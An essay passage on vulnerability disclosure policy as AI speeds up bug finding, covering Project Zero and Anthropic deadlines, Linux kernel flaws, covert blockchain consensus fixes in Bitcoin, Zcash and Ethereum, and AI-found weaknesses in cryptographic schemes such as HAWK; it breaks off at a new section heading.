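Anthropic generally plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks, and later if the patch is unusually hard to install or the product unusually common. Project Zero also used to wait 30 days after a patch, but it dropped that wait in November 2026 and now times publication only from the day it reports the flaw.

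The table shows how many days users get between the patch and the full details of a serious flaw under each rule, without extensions:

| Patch released | Project Zero's old rule | Project Zero now | Project Zero from January 2028 | Anthropic from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| Day 25 | 30 | 65 | 5 | 30 |
| Day 80 | 30 | 10 | None, since the details come out on day 30 | The deadline for an unfixed flaw passes on day 30 |

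When a vendor patches within 60 days, Project Zero now waits longer to publish than it did under its old rule, unless the vendor asks it to publish earlier. The change will mostly mean less time for users only as the limit falls.

Project Zero justifies the change by saying that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. It therefore treats the time from patch to exploitation as zero, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). On this view, withholding the details for a month hides nothing from attackers, and users put off updating because they wrongly believe the flaw is still secret.

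The Linux experiment supports much of this argument. A capable attacker can afford to spend a few dollars on every promising patch, and administrators shouldn't assume a flaw is safe because nobody has explained it yet. But the argument holds only if nearly all attackers are capable, and many simply use what others publish. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study of 18 flaws that attackers had been using in secret. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold. The study is old and doesn't separate the effect of an advisory from that of published exploit code, but it suggests that publicity brings in many people who were not attacking before.

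Delaying publication of a flaw's details helps less when more attackers can work from the patch alone. For a rough estimate, suppose users patch at a steady rate that leaves 35% of machines exposed after 28 days, as in the Qualys data. The attackers' total opportunity is the number of attackers able to use the flaw, multiplied by the days each machine stays exposed to them. Waiting 30 days to publish the details cuts that opportunity by about 54% if one attacker in five can work from the patch alone, but by only about 14% if four in five can.

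Publishing at once could still be better if the details persuaded people to patch faster. If four in five attackers can manage without the details, patching would have to be about 16% faster to match the total from waiting in this calculation, which seems possible. If only one in five can, patching would have to be about 2.2 times as fast, which seems much less likely. Project Zero says that defenders want the details, but it doesn't say how much faster they patch when they get them, and it would need that figure to settle the question.

 

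Attackers can often work out how a vulnerability works on their own, so the case for delaying an explanation is now weak. The case for delaying a working exploit is stronger, because it saves attackers the hardest part and contains nothing most users need to know. A finder could publish the advisory with the patch, the explanation a week or two later, and any exploit code only once most people have updated.

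Google still delays publication in at least one programme. According to Google, its bug bounty for flaws in its own products will automatically publish reports that earned $10,000 or more, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix. That programme is run by a different team from Project Zero, and its purpose is to teach researchers rather than to press vendors. Even so, vendors that receive Project Zero's reports could fairly ask for the same 30 days.

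### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two Linux flaws in the spring of 2026 showed what can go wrong when a fix exists but hasn't yet reached users. Both flaws let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it.

AI helped find the first, Copy Fail. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, had an idea about where to look, and Theori's AI tool found the flaw after about an hour of scanning, according to Xint Code, the team behind the tool. Theori told the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March and worked with it on a patch. On 29 April, 37 days after the report, Theori published the flaw with a working exploit. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* advertised that the same short script worked on every Linux distribution released since 2017.

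The kernel had a fix by then, but most people get their kernel from a distribution, and Theori had apparently not warned the distributions. Accounts differ on whether they had patches ready. CyberScoop reported that the major ones had issued patches before Theori published. Theori said that updates were "currently being distributed", but critics complained that the distributions' own advisories listed none that day. Four days later, in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Sam James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, was still asking exactly what the kernel team had been told. On 1 May CISA listed the flaw as exploited, and Microsoft planned a 12 May release of the fix for the part of Windows that runs Linux, according to Borecraft (2026).

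Nobody broke an embargo here. Theori could say that it had given the developers more than a month and that a patch existed, but many users were still exposed. A rule that counts days from "the patch" must therefore specify which patch. Under Anthropic's policy, the 30 days start once a patch is "available", and the stated purpose is to give downstream users time to install it. For software like the Linux kernel, serving that purpose would require starting the count when the distributions release their updates.

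The five-day embargo failed for Dirty Frag, a pair of linked flaws with much the same effect. It is unclear whether AI played any part in finding them. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 30 April. A fix for one entered the kernel's public code on 5 May. Kim told the distributions on 7 May, and the embargo began.

An unrelated third party published an exploit the same day, and Kim then released his own description and exploit at the maintainers' request, according to The Record. No distribution had a patch yet. LWN noted that nobody knew whether the third party had found the flaw independently. They may have worked it out from the fix, which had been public for two days. If so, anyone else could have done the same despite the five-day embargo.

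Kim also published a script that administrators could use to switch off the vulnerable parts of the kernel while they waited. It was the most useful thing he released. Publishing his exploit is harder to defend because it covered both flaws and gave everyone a complete attack, although the maintainers had asked him to publish and part of the method was already public.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), the kernel maintainer, announced a CVE number for the first flaw the next morning, and distributions rushed to release fixes, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. In a message quoted by Jan Schaumann (2026) in *Re: Linux kernel LPE*, Kim wrote that the 5 May fix had accidentally opened another way to take over a machine, which stayed open for about nine days. The people who published that further flaw claimed that older versions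 had it too. Either way, users who had quickly installed the first update soon needed another.

### Silent fixes

If a patch shows attackers where to look, maintainers may be tempted to release it without saying that it concerns security. Pantry's volunteers could describe version 4.3 as "tidier sorting" and announce the flaw two months later, when most households had updated. (Blockchain developers sometimes go further and disguise a fix.)

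Delaying disclosure after releasing a fix can work well where updates install automatically. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) describes gVisor, a Google program for running untrusted code in isolation, whose developers tend to publish the CVE entry long after they release the fix. Anyone who kept up with its regular releases had these fixes for most of a year before the public heard of the flaws.

Open-source projects often do something similar without planning to. In 97.1% of cases in the *PoCEvolve* sample, developers added the fix to the public code before the CVE entry appeared, by a median of 18 days. The sample includes only entries that link to a patch on GitHub, and a fix in the code may not yet be in a release that users can install. During that gap, an attacker who reads code changes may know more about the flaw than a user who waits for an advisory.

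AI makes this kind of secrecy much less effective. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, 13 of the 100 fixes came with a message that mentioned no problem an attacker could trigger, and the model still reproduced six of the flaws they fixed. When the researchers removed the messages from all 100 fixes, the model's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. They had told the model which changes to examine, but a real attacker would have to pick them out from many harmless ones. However, a failed attempt cost about $6, so trying 1,000 changes would cost about $6,000, and a cheaper first pass could discard most of them.

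The harm silent fixes do to defenders hasn't fallen in the same way. A company that installs only urgent updates will skip a security fix labelled "tidier sorting". Distributions also must choose which kernel fixes to carry into the older versions they support. Pu and colleagues note that this often takes dozens of days, and that distributions have overlooked some fixes for more than half a year. A silent fix makes such oversights more likely. Silent fixes are best kept for software that nearly everyone updates automatically, with an advisory to follow within days.

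### Early notices without details

Project Zero takes the opposite approach in its early notices, which name the affected product but not the flaw. Willis wanted the notices to alert the companies that have to pass a fix on, and to let the public follow the fix until it reaches users' devices. The list has done little to help the public do that so far, because 46 of its 57 dates are unknown.

Willis accepted that the notices might draw attention to unfixed flaws and would be an unwelcome distraction for vendors whose code nobody else builds on. He thought such vendors were a minority of the ones his team reports to.

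The more serious harm is to small projects. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could plausibly concern security. Once a notice has named the project, anyone watching its code can probably spot the fix immediately and start work on an exploit before users know there is an update to install. Testing nine such changes would cost an attacker less than $60 at the prices in the Linux experiment.

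A notice is safer for a large product with thousands of changes, or for one whose code stays private until the update is out. For a small open project, the finder could write privately to the few companies known to build on it, and name the project publicly only when a release is ready. Project Zero dislikes private warnings because they leak and favour whoever is on the list. But with Dirty Frag, the distributions got their private warning two days after the fix was public, and an earlier warning might have given them time to prepare an update.

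## Flaws in blockchain consensus

Blockchain developers have unusually strong reasons to hide what a fix is for. Their users hold money that a thief could take within minutes, and nobody can force them to update. Developers have sometimes kept the purpose of a fix secret for months, and in one case they told the public something false.

### How the computers agree

Suppose Ana pays Ben two coins. Her payment goes out to the network and joins others in a *block*, a batch of new entries for the shared record. On Bitcoin and Zcash, *miners* compete to add the next block by doing a great deal of computing, and the winner earns new coins. Ethereum replaced its miners in 2022 with *validators*, who put down a deposit that they can lose by breaking the rules. Each *node*, a computer that keeps its own copy of the record, checks the block for itself, including whether Ana owned the two coins and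 had not already spent them. If two valid blocks appear at about the same time, Bitcoin's nodes follow the branch that took more computing work to produce.

A consensus flaw can cause several kinds of trouble:

- *False coins.* If every node skips the same check, they all accept a block in which someone spends coins twice or creates them from nothing.
- *A split.* If nodes running different software disagree about a block, each group carries on with its own version of the record.
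- *Reversed payments.* When operators settle a split, they discard one version and the payments in it. Ben may have handed over a car for coins he no longer has. *Ethereum Chain split November 2020* (2020) warns that the discarded version can cover hours of activity.
- *A halt.* If a block crashes enough nodes, the network stops accepting payments. A bug that crashes only a few nodes is less serious, because the others still agree.

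### Why ordinary disclosure fits badly

Pantry had one group of maintainers, but several independent teams may write node software for the same blockchain, and other blockchains may have copied their code. Someone who reports a flaw to only one team leaves the others exposed. Telling all of them makes a leak more likely, and a leak is worth more to a thief here than elsewhere because forged coins are already money, while stolen passwords still have to be turned into it. To undo the theft, miners would have to agree to discard every block added since it happened, including everyone else's payments.

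Installing the fix is also risky while only part of the network has it. Suppose the new version rejects a kind of false payment that the old version accepts, and miners with 60% of the computing power have installed it. If an attacker gets a false payment into a block, the upgraded miners reject that block and build a branch without it. Old nodes consider both branches valid, so they switch to the upgraded miners' branch once it contains more computational work, and the split ends. If miners with only 40% have upgraded, the branch with the false payment continues to have more work. Upgraded nodes will never accept it, so the split lasts until more miners upgrade.

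A change like this, which only tightens the rules, is called a *soft fork*. A *hard fork* permits something the old rules forbid, so old nodes can't follow the new branch, however many miners support it, and every operator has to upgrade.

### Bitcoin's crash bug

On 17 September 2018, an anonymous reporter told developers of Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin node software, and of two related projects that a malformed block could crash their nodes. Gregory Maxwell, one of the developers who received the report, writes in *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144* (2018) that the reporter said the flaw could not create coins. Maxwell shared the report with four colleagues, and less than three hours after it was sent, one of them, Matt Corallo, realized that this was wrong. In recent versions of the software, nodes would accept a single payment in which a miner spent the same coins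 twice.

The crash and the forgery had the same cause and fix, so the developers could give people an honest reason to upgrade without mentioning the worse danger. Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) gives an almost hourly timeline. Corallo contacted the heads of one *mining pool*, a group of miners who combine their computing power, and told them only about the crash. They had upgraded 18 minutes later. The patch went public that evening, seven hours after the first report, with a test that demonstrated the crash. Maxwell had already made a hash commitment to a second test, which demonstrated the forgery.

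In the release announcement the next day, Bitcoin Core (2018) described a crash that only a miner willing to give up about $80,000 in income could cause. This was true of the crash, but it made exploiting the flaw look like a sure loss. A miner who used the flaw to create coins could also have kept the income if most of the network accepted the block.

The full danger stayed secret for three days. On 20 September someone described it on a public forum, and a second person reported having found it independently. The developers then published the full details. They believed that miners with more than half of Bitcoin's computing power had upgraded by then, which would in principle be enough to resolve a split in the chain.

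Nobody exploited the flaw on Bitcoin's main network, but the network might not have recovered smoothly if someone had. After the disclosure, someone used the flaw on Bitcoin's test network, where coins have no value. According to Bitcoin Optech, old nodes there accepted the double payment, tried to switch to the honest branch, and got stuck because they could not fully undo the payment. Their operators had to repair them by hand.

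### Zcash's missing file

Zcash lets people hide who pays whom and how much. Each hidden payment carries a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the nodes check that the payment follows the rules without seeing its contents. On 1 March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found an error in the academic paper on which these proofs relied. Anyone with a certain file left over from the system's setup ceremony could have forged proofs and created counterfeit coins. Because the amounts were hidden, nobody would have seen the counterfeits.

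The file was on a public website. Electric Coin Company (2019) later described its response. Gabizon told a second cryptographer, Sean Bowe, and then the chief executive and the chief technology officer. They took the file down and maintained a "cover story" that someone had deleted it by accident. Gabizon suggested an emergency hard fork. Bowe suggested hiding the fix in Sapling, a large upgrade the company had already planned, by moving the old payments to Sapling's new proof system. They chose Bowe's plan, and the company's other engineers worked on the upgrade without knowing that it fixed a flaw. Sapling took effect on 28 October.

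Other blockchains had copied the faulty system. On 13 November the company told two of them, Horizen and Komodo, that they had a serious flaw and should change their proof system, but it did not explain the cause. Horizen asked for the details before publication, and the company refused. The company calculated that these two projects accounted for more than two-thirds of the money at risk, and that telling the smaller ones would add more danger than protection. The smaller projects therefore learned of the flaw with everyone else on 5 February 2019.

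On 18 November, two days after Komodo acknowledged the warning, Bowe put the missing file back online, which is hard to reconcile with this caution. Zcash no longer needed the file to be secret, but a project still using the old setup did. Few people could have known how the file could be used, but that was also true in March, when the company thought it worth deleting.

The company believed that nobody had forged coins. It argued that very few people had the skill to find the flaw and that the records showed no sign of more coins leaving the hidden pool than had entered it. But the records would not reveal a forger who left the false coins in the pool or withdrew only a few.

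### Ethereum's unannounced fix

Geth (go-ethereum) was the most popular of several programs for running an Ethereum node. A version released in November 2019 had a bug that made it calculate a different result from the other programs for one unusual kind of transaction. A researcher, John Youngseok Yang, reported the bug on 15 July 2020. The Geth team fixed it with one line of code and released the new version five days later without mentioning the flaw.

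On 11 November, Optimism, a project building on Ethereum, sent a transaction of that kind and said it had triggered the bug on purpose, according to CoinDesk. Nodes running old versions of Geth split from the rest. They included the nodes of Infura, which connects many wallets and other services to Ethereum, so those services failed too. The next day, the Ethereum Foundation's *Geth security release* (2020) explained that about 30 blocks on the losing branch were worthless. It also mentioned another flaw, fixed in an earlier version, whose details the team was still withholding.

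In *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem* (karalabe, 2020), Péter Szilágyi, a team lead who posts as karalabe, defended keeping the fix quiet. He wrote that operators take weeks or months to install even a scheduled upgrade, so announcing a consensus fix invites an attack before they finish. The flaw had gone unnoticed for months, and he thought someone was much less likely to trigger it by accident than to exploit it after an announcement. Most nodes had updated by November and the network survived, so in his view the strategy had worked.

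His argument is reasonable for the network as a whole, but Infura's customers were harmed. One developer replied that the team could have quietly urged the largest node providers to upgrade. Another, Dankrad Feist, suggested waiting a week or two after the fix, then marking a later release as critical without explaining why. Feist also pointed out that the team could not tell operators that old versions were fine and still expect them to install hidden fixes.

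The next year, the Geth team tried being more open. It received a report of another consensus flaw on 17 August 2021 and announced the following day that a security release was coming, according to go-ethereum's *Minority split 2021-08-27 post mortem* (2021). The release came out on 24 August, and the network split again on 27 August. Operators had three days to upgrade before someone triggered the flaw, compared with 114 days after the earlier silent fix. Two incidents are too few to show which approach is safer, but an announcement does not guarantee that people will upgrade in time.

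### What a covert fix asks of operators

The three covert fixes differed in how long the secret lasted and in how much the developers misled people:

| | Bitcoin, 2018 | Zcash, 2018–19 | Ethereum, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew before the fix was out | A small group of developers | Four people at one company | The reporter and Geth developers |
| From report to fix | 30 hours | 241 days | 5 days |
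| From fix to full explanation | 2 days | 100 days | 114 days, after the network had split |
| What the public heard meanwhile | A true account of a lesser danger | A false reason for the missing file | Nothing |

Secrecy arguably protected people's money. Nobody is known to have stolen coins through any of these flaws, and announcing the Zcash flaw early could have let a thief with a copy of the file create unlimited coins.

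But blockchains appeal to people because nobody has to trust a central authority, and a covert fix requires thousands of operators to trust a few insiders. An operator who reads the code before installing it can no longer rely on the stated reason for a change. The Minnesota researchers disguised their faulty Linux patches in much the same way, so operators who get used to disguised changes would be easier to fool. Insiders can also sell their coins before bad news lowers the price, which is a reason for strict rules for them even if none has ever done so. An operator who doesn't know an update is urgent may put it off, as Infura did.

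Maxwell argued in his reply to Szilágyi that developers can often avoid the choice between announcing a flaw and quietly making a risky change. Bitcoin's developers once found that nodes might disagree about whether certain unusual signatures were valid. They first released software that would not pass on or mine payments with such signatures but still accepted blocks containing them. They then openly proposed a rule allowing only the most efficient signature format, and the network adopted it. The developers explained the flaw only after the rule had stopped such signatures from causing a split, even among outdated nodes.

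This method works when nodes can identify a dangerous payment with little computation. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, objected that Ethereum nodes often can't. Ethereum payments can run programs, and a node may have to run the whole program to determine whether it triggers the flaw. An attacker could make miners do a lot of this computation without paying for it.

Zcash developer Daira-Emma Hopwood described a different safeguard, in which each version of Zcash's original node software shuts itself down about 16 weeks after release. The developers therefore know when the last faulty copy will stop. Under the same rule, every vulnerable version of Geth would have stopped by about 9 November 2020, two days before the split. The drawbacks are that operators who miss an update go offline and the people who publish releases gain some power over everyone else. But operators know the rule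 in advance, and it removes old software from the network without anyone having to invent a reason to update.

Bitcoin Core adopted a written disclosure policy in July 2024. In announcing it, Antoine Poinsot (2024) admitted that the project had done a poor job of disclosing serious bugs and that many users therefore believed it had none. Under the current version, in Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories*, the developers publish a low-severity flaw two weeks after a major release that fixes it. They publish medium- and high-severity flaws two weeks after support ends for the last affected version, about a year after the fix. Two weeks before publishing details, they announce the number and severity of the flaws.

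On 2 November 2024, Cory Fields, a researcher at MIT, reported a memory error that could crash Bitcoin Core nodes. Four days later a developer proposed a fix under a title about improving "debug logging", according to The Block. Goegge (2026), *Public disclosure of one high severity Bitcoin Core advisory (CVE-2024-52911)*, explained the error publicly on 5 May 2026, eighteen months after Fields reported it. Given the Linux experiment by Pu and colleagues, a dull title probably hides a fix less well now than it did in 2018.

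That memory error was not a consensus flaw. The policy classes flaws as critical if they create coins, allow theft throughout the network or split it permanently, and it calls for a separate procedure for each critical flaw. Some of this flexibility is unavoidable, because the right plan depends on whether the developers can announce a lesser danger or hide the fix in a planned upgrade. But they could still promise in advance never to give a false reason for a change, to name who decides, and to set a deadline for the full explanation. They could also post a hash of that explanation when they release the fix.

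### What AI has found

Much of the research on AI and blockchain security concerns *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain. Anthropic, for example, has tested in a simulator how well its models can steal from them. A thief who exploits a real contract may empty it, but the nodes still agree on what happened, and the blockchain's own rules don't need to be fixed.

There is little public evidence that AI has found flaws in consensus itself. The clear cases all come from Zcash, and no comparable finding in the consensus rules of Bitcoin or Ethereum appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the Geth team has acknowledged fixing several consensus flaws that it never published.

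Most of the published AI findings about Ethereum are flaws that could disrupt nodes. In February 2026 the security company Octane announced that its AI had found a flaw in Nethermind, another program for Ethereum nodes. A malformed transaction could have stopped validators with 38% of the network from building their own blocks, according to ForkLog (2026). The validators would have lost income, but nobody could have forged coins. AI agents run by the Ethereum Foundation found a bug in networking code that could take a validator offline until someone restarted it.

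In *The triage is the product*, Nikos Baxevanis (2026) described that project and warned that most of the agents' candidates were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. Some crashes happened only in a test version of the software. Others needed a value that earlier checks would always block. Almost no candidates survived in mature, heavily audited code. The agents were also poor at finding bugs that need several valid steps in a particular order, which Baxevanis considers the most expensive kind. The 2018 Bitcoin flaw was a little like this. Spending coins twice crashed a node running recent software if the coins came from the same block, but created money if they came from an earlier one, and the human reporter noticed only the crash. Bitcoin News reported that a volunteer group using AI had found many serious flaws in Bitcoin wallets and code libraries, but named no consensus flaw among them.

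The first of the Zcash cases began on 23 March 2026, when Alex "Scalar" Sol, a researcher using AI, reported that the original node software, zcashd, had failed to check some proofs since July 2020. A dishonest miner could have taken coins from Sprout, the oldest of Zcash's hidden pools, which still held about 25,000. According to *Security Disclosure* (Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026), developers privately contacted four large mining pools, which all installed a patch within three days. The public release followed on 31 March. The response was quick because a few pools control most of Zcash's mining, although the network is meant to be decentralised. A second program, Zebra, did check the proofs, so an attack would have split the network, causing disruption but also exposing the theft.

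The OSV vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-35679* (2026) gives this flaw a low CVSS score of 3.5 out of 10. CVSS does not measure how much money an attacker could take, so finders should not use its score to decide how urgently a blockchain must act.

Sol reported more flaws in April, including a disagreement between zcashd and Zebra that could have split the network. It is less clear that AI found these, because *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI only for analysing and repairing them.

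On 29 May, the security researcher Taylor Hornby made the most serious finding, a missing check in Orchard, Zcash's newest hidden pool. Shielded Labs, which funds Zcash development, had hired him to look for flaws, and he used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. With the model's help, he also wrote a complete exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The flaw had existed for four years. In 2018 the Zcash company had taken comfort in how few people could find such a flaw, but this is much less reassuring now that AI models can help find them.

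The response was also much faster. According to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, a notice from the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), the lab's engineers received Hornby's report just before midnight on 29 May and confirmed it within hours. They began contacting miners and exchanges on the evening of 31 May. The following evening, they sent them software for a soft fork that was due to switch Orchard off a few hours later. ZODL explains that it started with this step because a direct repair would have revealed too much about the flaw. Just after midnight on 3 June, a hard fork corrected the flaw and switched Orchard back on.

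Operators had to take less on trust with the switch-off than with the covert repair of 2018, because anyone who read the new code could see what it did. Only the reason for it was secret. The code pointed attackers towards Orchard, but they could do nothing there once the switch-off took effect. Moving quickly did cause disruption. The first attempt to activate the soft fork failed, the network was unstable for a few hours after the second, and users complained after the hard fork that their wallets could not send coins.

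If others are searching for the flaw, keeping it secret for four days instead of 241 reduces the chance that someone else finds it before the fix. At the illustrative rediscovery rate of 1% a day used earlier, that chance falls from 91% to 4%.

The Zcash organisations then described the remaining danger differently. ZODL reported no evidence of exploitation and said the total supply was safe. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, agreed that an earlier attack was unlikely, but stressed that cryptography alone could not rule it out. Both statements can be true because of the *turnstile*, a rule that stops more coins from leaving a pool than entered it. If people had put 1,000 coins into Orchard and a forger had added 200 false ones, only 1,000 could ever leave. The total supply would be intact, but if the forger withdrew 200 first, honest owners would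 lose 200 coins. ZODL's reassurance was therefore incomplete for the people most at risk, those with money in Orchard.

The price of Zcash fell by more than half after the disclosure, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). On 28 July the network limited Orchard to withdrawals and opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, after developers had checked its design with formal mathematical proofs. As owners move their coins out through the turnstile, anyone can compare the withdrawals with the amount Orchard should contain. About 40,000 coins had moved on the first day, and 3.6 million remained in Orchard. Owners don't have to move their coins, so it may take a long time to establish whether anyone used the flaw before Hornby found it.

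## Weaknesses in cryptography that cannot be patched quickly

If the encryption that browsers, banks and phones share proves mathematically weak, people have to keep using it until they have moved to another method, which can take years. Nobody can switch it off the way Zcash's developers could switch off a faulty pool within days of learning about the flaw.

### A flaw in every correct copy

Much of this encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used method from the 1970s, relies on multiplication. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but finding the two factors of 8,633 takes some searching. RSA normally uses products with more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored one that large. A website can publish its product so that visitors can encrypt messages to the site, and keep secret the factors it needs to read them. Elliptic-curve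 cryptography, another common family, relies on the difficulty of a different problem, called the discrete logarithm.

A patch can correct a programmer's mistake in using RSA. But if someone discovers a fast way to factor large numbers, every program that uses RSA becomes insecure at once, even if it implements RSA correctly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported flaws in cryptographic methods themselves.

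The harm from breaking a cryptographic method depends partly on what people use it for. A *digital signature* lets a recipient check who sent a message or released a program. An attacker who breaks a signature method can forge signatures until everyone stops accepting that method. An attacker who breaks an encryption method can also read traffic collected in the past. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies collect encrypted traffic that they hope to read one day, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

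Suppose a hospital sends an encrypted patient record in 2027 that should stay private for 30 years, and the hospital changes its encryption in 2030. An eavesdropper who saved the message can still expose the patient if an attack on the old encryption becomes practical before 2057. Keeping the attack secret protects the record while the secret lasts, but no later fix can protect the saved copy.

### Moving to another method

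NIST had already finalised three replacements for RSA and elliptic curves in 2024, because large quantum computers, which nobody has yet built, could break both. The new standards use *post-quantum cryptography*, meaning methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Two of the standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about *lattices*, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

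Before replacing a cryptographic method, an organisation has to find every place where it uses it. The NSA's six-step advisory starts with this inventory, which covers website connections, wi-fi, certificates, login credentials and the signatures on software, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The organisation then upgrades its servers, issues new certificates and signs its software again. It can do some of this by changing settings, but many programs and devices contain their own cryptographic code, and each needs a separate update.

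Some equipment can't change its cryptography at all. For example, a device may check the signature on its start-up software with a method built into the hardware. The NSA warned that buying more such equipment could lead to "costly hardware replacement", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

The official deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography show how slow the process is. American federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends finishing the plans by 2028, the high-priority systems by 2031 and everything else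 by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Google called for the world to be ready by 2029, according to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*. Even Google's date allows years more than any disclosure deadline for a software bug.

During the change, many connections will use a *hybrid*. The two computers agree on one secret with the old method and another with the new one, then combine them into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to recover the key, so a hybrid also protects users if the new method turns out to be weaker.

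### The HAWK attack

HAWK was a candidate to become one of the new signature standards. NIST had asked for more candidates in 2022, and HAWK had reached the third round after two years of expert review. It appealed to NIST's reviewers mainly because it was efficient.

An Anthropic researcher set several copies of Claude Mythos Preview to work on HAWK, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the copies on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but nobody had established whether that was possible. One copy considered the idea and rejected it as infeasible. A second found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages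 the two agreed that the attack worked. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

The symmetry roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a challenge, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical. The designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the key size, but this would have made HAWK too large or slow to compete, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

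Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June 2026. On 28 July it published a full paper with working demonstration code, and the notice went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day.

Full publication was the right choice here. Nobody used HAWK, so an attacker had no systems to break into and no saved messages to read. The remedy was to stop considering HAWK as a standard, and reviewers needed to check the attack to decide that with confidence. Anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. During a long embargo, companies might have started building HAWK into products. The authors had the weeks between June and 28 July to look for a mistake, and it is hard to see what further secrecy would have achieved.

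Anthropic's other main result that day concerned AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The most common form of AES scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos Preview found a way to attack a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster than earlier methods, though the attack is still far from practical. This result was harder to check than the other one. The model took about a week to find the method, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

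Anthropic also published the prompts for the AES work and a record of the model's reasoning. Several of the prompts told the model to stop looking for easy results and keep trying. Releasing them was reasonable because the attack threatened nobody, but it also showed others how little guidance such a search needs. The company asked what researchers should do if a model broke cryptography in use, and said that academics, governments and industry would all have to help answer that question.

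### The lattice papers

On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent its findings to several cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It published four papers on 30 November. The most important described a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, cryptographic methods that people were using. The result was only theoretical, since the algorithm is faster than earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

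An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old method takes 2^n steps to break a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)^3). For a key of size 256, the old method takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^512, so the new method is far slower. For a key of size 4,096, the old method takes 2^4,096 steps and the new one takes only 2^1,728. The new method overtakes the old one at a key size of about 980, so it does not make smaller keys easier to break.

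Anthropic tried to turn its result into a practical attack and failed. It still lost some long-term confidence in *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that the other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without those patterns. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. It advised people to keep migrating to the standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources.

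The two weeks of secrecy had caused a scare. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly withholding cryptographic discoveries, and the next day *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer shared a link to the review group's website, which said the group advised on how to disclose a cryptographic break. He then had to explain that he was not announcing one, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

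The same day, the blockchain entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper, which he said had been part of a briefing he received. Unlike the finder in the Pantry example, he had not added random characters, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title from the hash, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait, and noted the irony that a group formed to give calm advice had itself fed the rumours. Two weeks of expert review seems justified, since nobody could know the result was harmless until several people had tried to extend it. But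 Anthropic could have said earlier that it knew of no way the result endangered systems in use.

Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* similarly recommends a short, dated statement of what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do. But if a company denies every false rumour, its silence about a true one will reveal that the rumour is true. Anthropic may already have faced this problem, because it also knew of weaknesses unrelated to lattices.

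### From 2 to 6 December

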